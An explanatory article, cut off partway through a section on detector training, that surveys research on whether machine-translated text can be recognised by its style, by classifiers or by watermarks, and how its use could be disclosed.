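# AI-generated translation: whether it can be recognised, and how it could be disclosed

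## Machine translation and the ways to identify it

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one language into another. It long required a separate tool such as Google Translate, but the general language models behind chatbots now also translate on request. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by choosing among likely continuations. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, describes literary translation as a deeply human activity but treats machine translation as a technology for practical jobs.

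A person might write a post in Polish, have a language model translate it into English, and publish the English on a forum under their own name. The opinions, the examples and the order of the argument come from the author, while the English wording comes from the model. Readers see only the English, and some will want to know how it was produced, perhaps because they distrust AI text in general or because a translation may contain mistakes that the author's English was too weak to catch. People disagree about whether those readers could tell on their own that a model translated the post, and about whether the author or the company behind the model should tell them.

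### From Polish to English, one token at a time

Suppose the post opens with *Wczoraj przydarzyło mi się coś głupiego*, roughly "something silly happened to me yesterday". A dedicated translation system, which only translates, first uses an encoder to convert the Polish tokens into lists of numbers that represent each token in the context of the others. A decoder then produces the English one token at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's numbers and the English produced so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks a token, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation until it picks the special token that ends the text. Developers train such a system on pairs of sentences, adjusting it to make the human translation in each pair more probable.

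A general language model usually has no separate encoder. Its input is one running text, the instruction to translate followed by the Polish post, and the English translation is the continuation. In both designs the probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities at each step. With F for the Polish sentence and e₁, e₂ and so on for the English tokens:

P(e₁ … e_T | F) = P(e₁ | F) × P(e₂ | e₁, F) × … × P(e_T | e₁ … e_{T−1}, F)

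Some invented numbers show what this does to the opening line. Let "Something" have a probability of 0.5 as the first token, with "Yesterday" and "A" sharing most of the rest. The Polish adjective covers both "stupid" and "silly", so the model might then give "stupid" 0.5 and "silly" 0.3. If the tokens of "happened to me yesterday" get 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.9, the "stupid" version ends up with a total probability of about 0.19 and the "silly" version with about 0.11. Neither is wrong, and neither is "A silly thing happened to me yesterday". Three good options per sentence, over a post of thirty sentences, make some 200 trillion good translations. (Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in a model's word choices, depend on this freedom.)

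No system can compare every candidate translation, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different strings of twenty tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Dedicated translation systems therefore tend to keep a handful of promising partial translations and extend those. Chatbots more often pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, which is why the Polish author could submit the same post twice and get two different English versions.

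*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) compares a dedicated translation system, OPUS-MT, with OpenAI's general model GPT-5 on 600 subtitle sentences. One annotator wrote an idiomatic Swedish version of each sentence, and another judged GPT-5's version equally acceptable in about 40% of cases and better in 36 of the 600. The researchers had picked sentences that OPUS-MT translated badly (it turned "this dope watch" into the Swedish for "this drug watch"), so GPT-5 would probably match the human version more often on ordinary sentences.

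The user also has some control over the style. *Translationese-index* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had two language models translate the same English paragraphs into Chinese twice, once with a prompt for a literal version and once with a prompt for an idiomatic one. Three native speakers then compared 50 such pairs, and in 92% of them the majority said the literal version sounded more translated. Because a single model can produce both kinds of text, it is hard to describe machine translation as having one fixed style.

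### Translationese

Linguists noticed decades ago that translated text differs from text first written in the same language. In 1986 Martin Gellerstam, who was studying Swedish fiction translated from English, called this difference translationese. In a classic example retold by Kunz and colleagues, English speakers readily say "a silly thing happened", with an adjective and an all-purpose noun, while Swedes prefer the equivalent of "something silly happened". Swedes would understand the word-for-word translation, *en fånig sak hände*, but would write it less often.

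In *An assessment of the translation-specificity of over-represented multi-word patterns*, Nilsson later counted a similar pattern, the Swedish words *och som* ("and who", "and which"). They occur 61 times in a collection of original Swedish fiction and 100 times in the matching collection of fiction translated from English. In 82 of those 100 cases they introduce a further relative clause, and in 20 of those 82 the English original has neither the "and" nor the "which". For example, a café "he liked called My American Cousin" became, in Swedish, a café that he liked and that was called My American Cousin. Grammatical differences explain much of the excess, since Swedish uses constructions like "killing her victims" less often. In other places the translator chose the most explicit wording available.

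The word *translationese* acquired a bad reputation. Earlier writers had proposed "third language" and "third code", and by the early 2000s many translation scholars preferred "the language of translation". Jiménez-Crespo (2023), in *"Translationese" (and "post-editese"?) no more*, traces their objection to the term's suggestion that translations are defective, which harmed translators' standing. Computational linguists kept the term, mostly as a neutral label for statistical patterns. The neutral sense is better because the patterns also appear in high-quality professional translations, according to evidence that *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty* (2026) draws on.

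The first programs for recognising translations came in the 2000s. They were classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort texts into classes. Baroni and Bernardini (2006), in *A new approach to the study of translationese*, trained one on Italian articles about geopolitics, and it correctly sorted 86.7% of them as translations or originals. Ten people, five of them professional translators, did clearly worse on average at the same task.

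Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, showed that a program can recognise translations from the frequencies of 300 function words alone (words like "the", "of" and "therefore"). They used only function words so that the topic of a speech could not give it away. They tested the program on speeches from the European Parliament, half first given in English and half translated into English from five other languages, which they cut into pieces of about 2,000 words. It classified 96.7% of the pieces correctly. "Therefore" was more common in translations (0.287% of words, against 0.153% in originals), and "he" was less common (0.115% against 0.286%). One possible reason is that translators spell out connections that the original leaves implicit, and replace "he" with "the man" or a name.

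Part of the pattern, though, comes from the source language. When Koppel and Ordan trained a classifier on translations from French and tested it on translations from Italian, or the reverse, accuracy stayed around 91%. When either the training or the test translations were from Finnish, accuracy mostly fell to about 60%, not far above guessing. A classifier trained on translations from French could therefore do poorly on the Polish author's post, which is also likely to be much shorter than 2,000 words.

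*Translationese* (Tirkkonen-Condit, 2002) found that people could not readily identify translations. They relied on one cue, taking a text to be original if it contained words and constructions peculiar to the target language, whether or not it was. Software can detect differences that readers miss. *Emerging trends* (Church, Li and colleagues, 2025) took 10,000 Wikipedia sentences first written in French and another 10,000 translated into French, hid one token in each and had a language model predict it. The model succeeded in 50.4% of the originals and 34.6% of the translations. The paper remarks that native speakers, by contrast, may not be aware that Wikipedia uses translation. In Spanish the gap was much smaller, 38.5% against 34.6%.

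### Translated, translated by a machine, written by a machine

In all of the early work the translators were people. The classifiers therefore answered the question whether a text is a translation, which is separate from whether a machine translated it and from whether a machine wrote it in the first place. Discussions of "AI text" run these together constantly, and the answers come apart:

| Text | Is it a translation? | Did a machine translate it? | Did a machine write it? |
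|---|---|---|---|
| The Polish author's post in a language model's English | Yes | Yes | No |
| An English novel in a human translator's Swedish | Yes | No | No |
| An essay that a chatbot composed directly in German | No | No | Yes |
| A chatbot's English essay that Google Translate turned into German | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "no" for the Polish post holds only if the model did nothing but translate. If the author also asks it to improve the text, and it adds an argument of its own, a machine has written part of the post. The "yes" in the middle column can also weaken if the author does a lot of post-editing, which means correcting the machine's English by hand.

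In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier built to detect translations would also flag text that language models had composed directly in German. They trained it only on human-written and human-translated parliamentary speeches, and it correctly classified 99.79% of new German speeches of those two kinds. It also labelled 60.2% of the texts composed by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37.6% of those by Llama 3.3 as translations. The models may work partly in English internally, or they may imitate the many translations in their training data; the experiment doesn't show which.

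The same classifier flagged every one of the human speeches that either model had translated into German, so it did catch machine translations without ever having trained on one. But it put them in the same class as human translations, and could not have said which were which. (On a stricter set of speeches, limited to confirmed native speakers, the share it caught fell to 76% for Gemini's translations and 61% for Llama's.)

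*Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen, 2026) tests whether a detector can tell human from machine translation. It pairs human and machine translations of the same source sentences, so that a detector can't succeed by recognising the subject matter. In plagiarism disputes, an investigator may have both texts and need to know which is the original. *Machine Translation Models are Zero-Shot Detectors of Translation Direction* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) presents a method that correctly identified the original for 82–96% of machine-translated documents and 60–81% of human-translated ones, depending on the model. Forum readers can't use this method on the Polish post because they never see the Polish text.

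### Reading the style, checking a mark, being told

Readers who want an answer can judge the style themselves or with a classifier. They can check for a hidden mark, if the company that runs the model puts one in its output and lets outsiders test for it. They can also rely on the author to tell them. The Polish post's author could answer all three questions in a sentence, but readers would have to take the answer on trust.

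Detection by style or by hidden marks can be wrong. Recall is the share of texts of one class that a detector correctly identifies, and a false positive here is a human text that the detector wrongly flags as machine-made. The counts below come from one of the tests by Yemanberhan and colleagues, in which Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4 had to label English translations of EU legal texts without seeing any examples. The test included 600 human translations, and the machine row gives the average for the seven systems that translated the same sentences.

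| | Labelled machine | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translations | 138 | 462 | 600 |
| Human translations | 156 | 444 | 600 |

The model correctly identified 138 of the 600 machine translations, a recall of 23%. Its recall for human translations was 74%, but it labelled the other 156 as machine translations. As a result, fewer than half of the 294 texts it labelled as machine translations were. This was a general model with no training for the task, and purpose-built classifiers do much better. For instance, Baroni and Bernardini's classifier had a recall of 83.3% for translated articles.

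When machine translations are rare, even a good detector can wrongly flag more texts than it correctly flags. For example, if a forum has 1,000 translated posts, 40 of them machine-translated, a detector with 90% recall that wrongly flags 5% of human translations would correctly flag 36 posts and wrongly flag 48.

Wein, Serbina and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lost in Translation, and Found* that translation leaves a recognisable style even where readers notice nothing. Their classifier scored 94%, averaged over both classes, at telling English originals from translations into English. Yemanberhan and colleagues, however, found that good machine translation remains hard to tell from human work. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark what those systems generate, but exempts systems that leave the meaning of the user's input substantially unchanged. Anyone who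 regards translation as mere assistance could cite that exemption. Some readers and editors would rather require whoever publishes the text to add a visible note. Someone convinced that good machine translation is undetectable might demand marks at the source because detection would fail, or might decide that an unenforceable rule is not worth having.

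## The view that machine translations keep a recognisable style

Wein and colleagues' conclusion that translation leaves a recognisable style applies to all translations, including human ones. A stronger version of the view, specific to language models, holds that a model turning a Polish post into English and a model turning a British news article into Chinese leave much the same traces, so someone who has learned the signs in one language knows roughly what to look for in another. This is reasonable to expect, because the structure of the source sentence influences every model's translation, developers teach models to translate from many of the same collections of sentence pairs, and chatbots from different companies overuse many of the same words.

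### Literal phrasing

The influence of the source language is easiest to see in idioms and small points of grammar. In the Swedish dataset of Kunz and colleagues, the older system, OPUS-MT, translated a film character's remark about a house, "it's got good bones", as *Den har bra ben*, which is literal and loses the meaning. GPT-5 wrote that the house "has good basic prerequisites". Swedes would speak of a good frame, *bra stomme*. For "I had an old bone to pick with you", GPT-5 used the wrong Swedish idiom, roughly "I had an old horn in your side", instead of the one about an unplucked goose. GPT-5's versions are less crude than OPUS-MT's, but they would still sound odd to a Swede.

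Kunz and colleagues also had smaller language models compare a literal and an idiomatic Swedish translation of the same English sentence. The models often gave the literal version the higher probability. They chose the idiomatic one more often when the prompt left out the English source, so seeing the English seems to be part of the reason they favour literal translations.

*Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from *Pinocchio* in which three models make the same mistake. Italian can use the future tense for a guess, so *Sarà l'effetto dell'acqua del mare* means that something must be the effect of the sea water. Two professional translators both wrote "must have", but two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 all wrote "It will be the effect of the sea water". The models could have made this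 mistake independently, since the Italian future has one obvious English counterpart, "will".

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, measured how common such phrasing is. They collected 200 English documents (news, scientific papers, Wikipedia entries and posts from the question site Quora) and 100 German ones (news and Quora posts). Five language models translated the English into Chinese and the German into English. Three expert translators then highlighted every passage they found too literal, either because a phrase sounded wrong or because the sentence kept the structure of the source. A document's score is the share of its length that was highlighted, averaged over the three translators. The researchers counted documents scoring above 0.2 as clearly affected.

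| Translations clearly affected | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B, a model specialised in translation | 36% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 43% | 50% |
| GPT-4, with a prompt asking for natural style | 35% | 53% |
| GPT-4, then asked to polish its own translation | 25% | 42% |

Problems with sentence structure outnumbered problems with phrasing by about two to one in Chinese and five to one in English. In a typical phrasing problem, a model used 遭受 for "suffer" in "cats suffer night blindness", though Chinese speakers don't normally use that verb with an illness. In another, a German phrase meaning "improve the quality of life" became "gain more quality of life". Some faults are much milder. One example of unnatural structure is "However, at high temperatures this hardness did diminish somewhat", where the preferred version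 moves "at high temperatures" to the end. Many English editors would leave that sentence alone, so a document can lose points for faults few readers would notice.

### Where the literalness comes from

Language models are trained on enormous amounts of naturally written Chinese and English before developers train them to translate, so it is odd that they write phrases like "gain more quality of life". Li and colleagues attribute this to a later stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on instructions paired with good answers. For translation, many of these pairs come from the test sets of translation competitions. The three translators marked a sample of 500 training pairs in the same way as the model output, and 40.4% of the English–Chinese pairs and 34.2% of the German–English pairs were above the 0.2 threshold.

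People wrote those reference translations, which are the closest the study has to a separate set of human translations to compare with the models. By this measure, human translators are not far behind GPT-4 (43% into Chinese). The comparison is rough because the training items are mostly single sentences and the model translations are whole documents. Still, it suggests that models learned much of their machine-sounding style from human translators.

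The table also shows that asking GPT-4 for natural style helped in Chinese and slightly hurt in English, while asking it to polish a finished translation helped in both. This suggests that GPT-4 could write more natural sentences than it did when simply asked to translate.

To test the explanation, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on about 31,600 sentence pairs. They trained one version of each model on the original references, one on GPT-4's direct translations, and one on the original references after GPT-4 had polished them. The expert translators then ranked the output of the three Llama versions from 1 (best) to 3. For Chinese, the version trained on polished references had an average rank of 1.4, against 2.3 for the original references and 2.2 for GPT-4's direct translations. For English, the ranks were 1.7, 2.3 and 2.0. An automatic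 estimate of translation quality also rose slightly, so the more natural style did not reduce accuracy. Removing the least natural fifth of the training pairs also improved both naturalness and quality, but removing much more did harm.

Polished training data also helped in translations from English into Icelandic, Czech, German and Russian, where naturalness was measured only by perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model). Perplexity fell in all four languages, but it is a weak stand-in for human judgement. Its correlation with the translators' highlighting was 0.34 in Chinese and 0.21 in English.

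The remedies improved the translations, but the translators only ranked the new versions and did not repeat the highlighting, so it is unknown how many documents would still be above the threshold. The explanation gives the strong view some support, because shared training data would give different models the same faults in several languages. But developers can change training data, so a style that comes from it may not last.

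### Sentence length, connectives and vocabulary

Judging whether a phrase is too literal takes a trained reader, while a program can count sentence lengths and the word "but". Kong and Macken (2025), in *Decoding Machine Translationese in English-Chinese News*, did this with four collections of news published after 2022. The first was 2,000 articles written in Chinese, from People's Daily and Xinhua. The second was 200 articles written in English, from outlets like *The Economist* and *The Guardian*. The third held Chinese translations of the English articles by five dedicated systems, among them Google Translate and DeepL. The fourth held translations of the same articles by six language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. (Some of the models refused to translate a few articles, mainly about war or politics, so this collection has 1,152 texts instead of 1,200.)

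They described each text with 236 measurements in five layers, and trained five standard kinds of classifier on them. The figures are average accuracies.

| Layer | What it measures | Original Chinese or machine translation? | Language model or dedicated system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Variety of vocabulary, shares of nouns, verbs and so on | 97.7% | 61.9% |
| Syntactic | Sentence length, grammatical relations between words | 98.5% | 60.5% |
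| Readability | Estimated difficulty, how concrete the words are | 86.9% | 55.3% |
| "Translatability" | Leftover English, untranslated sentences, abbreviations | 70.7% | 58.3% |
| Grammatical sequences | Runs of one to three word classes, such as adjective then noun | 97.3% | 62.5% |
| All five | | 98.9% | 69.4% |

The three features that best separated original Chinese from machine translation were all measures of sentence length. Half of the original articles averaged 50 characters or more per sentence, while the median translation averaged fewer than 40. The translations also varied less, mostly averaging between 30 and 45 characters, compared with about 37 to 63 for the originals. Words for "but" and "however" were more than twice as common in the translations. Kong and Macken attribute this to English journalists using such words more than Chinese journalists do, and to both kinds of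 system translating them one by one instead of restructuring the sentence as a Chinese writer would.

Classifiers distinguished language models' translations from Chinese journalists' original articles about as accurately (98.7%) as they did translations by older, dedicated systems (98.8%). They were much less accurate at telling the two kinds of system apart, scoring 69%, when always guessing "language model" would have scored 54%. The language models used a more varied vocabulary. The dedicated systems used about twice as many brackets, mostly because they put the original English spelling in brackets after a person's Chinese name, and DeepL produced seven of the ten texts with the most brackets. The classifiers also had difficulty separating Chinese companies' models from foreign ones (67%), which fits the idea that models from different places converge on a similar style.

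The 98.9% result may not reflect a style specific to machine translation, because Kong and Macken included no human translations. Their classifiers may have recognised translation in general, as Koppel and Ordan's did, or even British journalism. *The Economist* and Xinhua cover different things in different ways, and a human translator of an *Economist* article would also have to deal with the same "buts" and short sentences. The experiment shows that machine-translated foreign news reads differently from Chinese state media, but it would be little help to a Chinese reader trying to tell whether a person or a program translated a particular article.

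Sentence length is an unreliable sign in another way. Liu and colleagues had models write deliberately literal and deliberately idiomatic Chinese versions of the same English paragraphs. They expected the literal versions to have shorter sentences, but those sentences were about 7% longer. The literal versions also had more function words (50.2% of all words, against 46.5%) and more pronouns (5.9% against 5.2%). The extra pronouns make sense, because Chinese can often leave out a "he" or "it" that English needs, and a literal translation keeps it.

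Limited vocabulary was once one of the better signs of machine translation, but it now appears to be a weak one. Older research found that machine translation used fewer different words and repeated them more. In the Swedish dataset, the number of different words per 100 words of text was 33.0 for OPUS-MT, 34.8 for GPT-5 and 35.0 for the human translator, so the gap has nearly closed, at least on subtitles. Liu and colleagues' literal and idiomatic versions were also nearly the same on this measure (0.734 and 0.739).

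### Favourite words and constructions

The patterns described so far come from the source text or from how models learn to translate. A stylistic tic is a word, construction or habit that a language model uses more often than human writers do, whatever the task. If tics carried over into translations, they would be the most useful sign of machine translation, because human translators have no particular reason to share them.

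Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gives the widest evidence that AI overuses words with similar meanings in different languages. For each language he took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out, gave the first half of each to GPT-4.1-mini, and compared the model's continuation with the journalist's original second half. In English the verb "emphasize" occurred in 16 of the human continuations and 5,180 of the model's. Verbs meaning emphasise, stress or highlight were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Nouns for importance or priority were on the list in 20, and adjectives like "innovative" and "groundbreaking" in 18. Some of these languages, like Finnish and Tamil, are not historically related to English.

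"Not X but Y" is the tic that readers complain about most in English, and Chinese readers complain about the equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y*. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,285 answers by five commercial models to Chinese prompts with a collection of human answers, essays and dialogue. The models used the construction between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often per character as the human writers. In a sentence like "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", the first half is useful if the user has just upgraded the CPU to no effect, but it is padding if nobody has mentioned the CPU. Of 307 uses by the models, 52.8% were correct but unneeded in this way, and only four were wrong. A third of the human uses were also unneeded, but that figure is based on only 33 examples.

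Peng and colleagues also found a likely cause. Developers often train chatbots with reward models, which are programs that score answers. Three of the five reward models that Peng's team tested usually scored "not X, but Y" above a reordered "Y, not X", even where the contrast served no purpose. Chatbots trained with similar reward models would end up with similar habits of phrasing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites a comparison by Druck and colleagues of English web articles that people wrote before ChatGPT with articles on matching topics by nine recent models. GPT-6 Astra used such constructions (including "rather than" and "not just") at about 12 times the human rate.

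Punctuation is less well studied. Overuse of em dashes is probably the best-known sign of AI writing in English, but according to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), people had noted it only informally and never analysed it. The paper traces the overuse to markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists that is common in training data.

These findings are about text that models wrote themselves, and they may not apply to translation, where a model has less freedom. If a Polish post contains no contrast, a faithful model has no reason to write "not X but Y". If the post does contain one (*nie X, tylko Y* is ordinary Polish), the contrast in the English comes from the author. A model's habits could more easily show where it has to choose between near-synonyms. The Polish verb *zaznaczył* can become "noted", "pointed out" or "emphasized", and a model with GPT-4.1-mini's habits might choose "emphasized"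 too often. None of these four papers tested this.

The tics may also not form one stable style. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which presents collections of model-written English and Czech, cites earlier findings that each model departs from human writing in its own way and that the departures vary by genre, so that there is "no single 'AI language'". The models matched human style better in English than in Czech. Human usage is also changing. Juzek tracked the 20 words that models most overuse in each language in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, by 15% on average over all 34, while comparison words became slightly rarer. Whether journalists are absorbing the vocabulary or using the models, a word like "emphasize" becomes weaker evidence of a text's origin each year.

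### Scoring how translated a text sounds

Liu and colleagues' translationese index scores each translation on how strongly it shows signs of translationese. It comes closest to a direct test of whether the same kind of literalness appears in several languages.

They made two copies of the same small language model (Qwen 2.5, with half a billion parameters) and trained one on their literal Chinese translations and the other on the idiomatic ones. To score a new translation y of a source text x, they gave both copies the source and computed the probability that each would assign to the translation. The index is the difference of the logarithms:

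index(y | x) = log P_literal(y | x) − log P_idiomatic(y | x)

The number is positive when the translation looks more like the literal training examples and negative when it looks more like the idiomatic ones.

One of their examples is from *Oliver Twist*, where three bystanders "offered no interference" in a scuffle. A literal Chinese translation is 他们没有进行干涉, roughly "they did not carry out interference", and an idiomatic one is 他们没敢上前阻拦, "they didn't dare step forward to stop it". The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity each sentence has four tokens.

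| | Copy trained on literal text | Copy trained on idiomatic text | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 他们 / 没有 / 进行 / 干涉 (literal) | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.012 | ln(0.06 / 0.012) = 1.61 |
| 他们 / 没敢 / 上前 / 阻拦 (idiomatic) | 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.00072 | 0.6 × 0.08 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.00864 | ln(0.00072 / 0.00864) = −2.48 |

The first token, "they", has the same probability in both copies and cancels out. Subtracting is meant to do the same, roughly, for a text's names, topic and genre. One copy isn't enough, because in this example even the copy trained on idiomatic text gives the literal sentence the higher probability (0.012 against 0.00864), probably because a literal translation is easier to predict from its source. Liu and colleagues saw the same problem in their data. The idiomatic copy alone could not sort the two kinds of translation at all, the literal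 copy alone sorted 80% correctly, and the difference between the two sorted 95.8% correctly.

The researchers had trained both copies only on one model's translations of *Oliver Twist*. The index was still 90% to 95% accurate on other Dickens novels, on modern blogs and magazines, and on translations by a different model. Without retraining, it reached 79% for translations from English into German and 82% for French, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best cut-off for each test set. The results are good evidence that literal translations have something in common across languages. The common feature may simply be closeness to the source, which a model can check in any language it knows.

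The index did less well on ordinary machine translations, which nobody had deliberately made stiff or natural. Five people compared 150 pairs of these and all agreed on which sounded more translated in only 39. The index matched their choice in 85% of those 39 pairs, and it matched the majority in 58% of the pairs where they split three to two. Its correlation with people's average ratings was 0.42. Readers often disagree about which of two machine translations has more of the style, so there may not be much more for a better index to detect. Like Wastl and colleagues' method, the index needs the source text.

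### Novels

The best evidence comparing machine translations with human ones comes from fiction, where the same book often has several published translations. Scalena and colleagues used novels in seven languages, each with two professional translations into English, and had three small language models translate them again. For each language and model, they trained a classifier to identify whether a paragraph came from the first translator, the second translator or the machine. Accuracy ranged from 77% for Japanese to 99% for Chinese and averaged 86%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

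This supports the general view, since the machine's style differed from that of both human translators. Features that wouldn't carry over to another book, such as how each translator spells a character's name, may have helped the classifiers. Human readers did far worse than the software. Two people who labelled 100 paragraphs of *Pinocchio* as human or machine translation were right about 60% of the time.

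The machine's style was also fairly hard to change through prompting. When the researchers put 20 paragraphs by one of the translators into the prompt and asked for a consistent translation, the share of output that the classifier attributed to that translator rose from 8–10% to only 24–32%, depending on the model. These were small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may imitate translators better.

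In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) used 106 novels in 16 languages, including Polish. They replaced every word with its grammatical category, so that "Ivan asked Dmitry" became "proper noun, past-tense verb, proper noun", and trained a classifier to tell paragraphs of original English novels from paragraphs of translated ones. Using only grammar, it was right for 76% of paragraphs from books it had not seen. The translations easiest to recognise on this measure came from the newest system, TranslateGemma, a language model that Google tuned for translation. The classifier mistook 15.3% of them for original English, compared with 21.4% of Google Translate's and 27.5% of the human translations.

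The ranking may partly reflect the age of the books, because the classifier could have picked up differences between Victorian and current grammar. The English originals date from 1800 to 1930, and many of the human translations may too, while TranslateGemma writes modern standard English. In addition, Griebel and Underwood used the small 4-billion-parameter version of the model.

The paper mainly examines whether a translation has to sound foreign to be faithful. If so, no amount of engineering could produce an accurate translation that read like an original, and the strong view would have a deep reason behind it. The paper measures fluency by how closely a paragraph's grammar resembles original English, and estimates faithfulness with COMET-KIWI, a program that compares a translation with its source. After allowing for paragraph length, the correlation between the two was −0.08 for human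 translations, −0.05 for Google Translate and +0.01 for TranslateGemma, so any trade-off is barely visible. The paper also points out that COMET-KIWI may reward translations for sticking to the structure of the source, which would produce a small negative correlation even without a real conflict.

### Translationese without a translation

Valentini and colleagues have the broadest evidence for the strong view, but the same experiment also raises one of the bigger problems for it. They trained classifiers for four languages besides German, and these also caught most of the translations by Gemini and Llama: 95–100% for Spanish, 92–100% for Greek, about 93% for English and 78–83% for Pashto, a language with few digital resources. Machine translations thus have the usual marks of translation in five languages, three of which are not closely related to English.

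But the same classifiers also flagged texts that nobody had translated. In Spanish they labelled 56.6% of what Gemini composed directly and 34.7% of what Llama composed as translations, close to the German figures. The rates were lower in Greek and Pashto, which is surprising if weak command of the language is the cause. One explanation the researchers offer is that the training data for German and Spanish contain more translated text for a model to imitate. The English classifier also flagged some directly written English at first. On the stricter set of native speakers' speeches, it flagged almost none, while the German classifier still flagged 18 to 26 percentage points more.

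The details in German show what kind of pattern survives. The strongest single sign of an original German text was the little word *auch* ("also", "too"), which native speakers use constantly. A sign of translation was *äußerst* ("extremely"). The models mostly avoided *äußerst*, but they used *auch* about as sparingly as translators do. A reader can notice an odd word, whereas hardly anyone notices that a common one is a bit too rare. When a native speaker labelled a small sample, none of Gemini's directly written German sentences struck them as translated, though the classifier flagged most of Gemini's longer texts. (The annotators were also authors of the paper, and the sample had only 60 sentences per language.)

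A post on a German forum that sounds translated could therefore be a human translation, a machine translation or something a chatbot composed in German. Because the style is widespread, it is a poor way to identify machine translation.

### Which patterns recur

Sorting the patterns by where researchers have found them shows how uneven the evidence is.

| Pattern | In machine translations | In text models wrote directly |
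|---|---|---|
| Literal phrases and source-like structure | Chinese, English, Swedish | Not counted separately |
| Word frequencies typical of translations | German, Spanish, Greek, Pashto, English | German, Spanish; less in Greek and Pashto |
| Many words for "but" | Chinese | Not measured |
| Shorter, more even sentences | Chinese news | Not measured |
| Original names in brackets | Chinese, mainly dedicated systems | Not measured |
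| Verbs like "emphasise" | Not measured | 24 of 34 languages |
| "Not X but Y" | Not measured | English, Chinese |
| Em dashes | Not measured | English |

Only the first two rows have evidence from translations into several languages, and both describe something that human translators also do. Some patterns clearly belong to one language or one system. The missing *auch* is specific to German. In Spanish, Llama used the article *el* less than half as often as Gemini or human writers, which Valentini and colleagues found in no other source of Spanish text. No study here has counted how often translations contain the tics that people most associate with AI.

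Nearly every experiment also involves translation into or out of English, so a pair such as Polish to Czech is untested. The most recent general model whose translations these studies examined is GPT-5, from 2025, and most of the vocabulary gap had already disappeared from its translations. The missing entry in the "not X but Y" row would be simple enough to fill. A study could have current models and human translators translate a few thousand articles into Chinese or English, count the construction in both sets, and check whether each instance was already in the source.

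## How software is trained to detect machine translation

Researchers who build detectors collect translations whose origin they know and train a program to find whatever separates the human ones from the machine ones. They rarely give the program a list of signs such as em dashes. Many want to keep machine translations out of the texts used to train new translation systems, since too many can make those systems worse. They therefore often have both the source text and its translation, unlike the forum readers of the Polish post.

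### The training examples

Van der Werff, van Noord and Toral (2022), in *Automatic Discrimination of Human and Neural Machine Translation*, paired every German news sentence with two English translations, one by a person and one by the translation service DeepL, so that a program could not succeed by recognising the topic. The sentences came from the test sets of WMT, an annual translation competition. DeepL was unlikely to have trained on these. If it had, it might have imitated the human translations.

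Matched pairs still contain accidental clues. DeepL makes users choose between British and American English, and because the researchers chose British, "programme" became a sign of machine translation. So did the correct spelling of the Greek football club Olympiakos, because a human translator had misspelled it. Backticks and dashes were signs of human translation. When the researchers standardised the punctuation, their best sentence classifier scored 67.0% instead of 66.1%, so it had not depended on punctuation. DeepL's version was identical to the human one in 3.9% of the test sentences, and no detector that works on single sentences could tell those apart.

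### Counting features

The oldest method is to decide in advance what to count. The researcher turns each text into a list of numbers, such as average sentence length or the frequency of "therefore", and the program learns a weight for each number. In the simplest version, the detector multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and labels the text "machine" if the total is above zero:

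score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Van der Werff and colleagues found that DeepL never used "nearly" and generally preferred "almost". In an invented example, a detector gives "almost" a weight of +0.8, "nearly" −0.9 and "programme" +0.5, and sets the constant b to −0.2. A sentence containing "almost" and "programme" but not "nearly" scores 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.1, so the detector labels it a machine translation. A sentence containing only "nearly" of the three words scores −0.9 − 0.2 = −1.1.

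One argument for this method comes from translation theory. Scholars expect translators to simplify and to spell things out. According to Valentini and colleagues, Volansky and others trained classifiers on features that measure these tendencies in a 2015 study. Another argument is that the weights are easy to inspect, which is how van der Werff's team discovered the misspelled football club.

Features work very well for telling translations from original texts, as Koppel and Ordan's and Kong and Macken's results show. They work much less well for telling human translations from machine translations. Van der Werff's team trained a classifier on single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and it was right for 54.9% of sentences, where guessing would give 50%. On whole news articles, it reached 60.7% for DeepL's translations and 64.8% for Google's. Earlier studies reported quite high accuracy,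 but they tested older translation systems that wrote noticeably worse English.

### Fine-tuned encoders

Most recent detectors learn their own features. They start from an encoder similar to the one in a dedicated translation system, but one that has already learned a good deal about normal usage from a large collection of text. Researchers add a small output layer, which converts the numbers the encoder produces at the first position into a probability that the text is a machine translation, and continue training on labelled examples.

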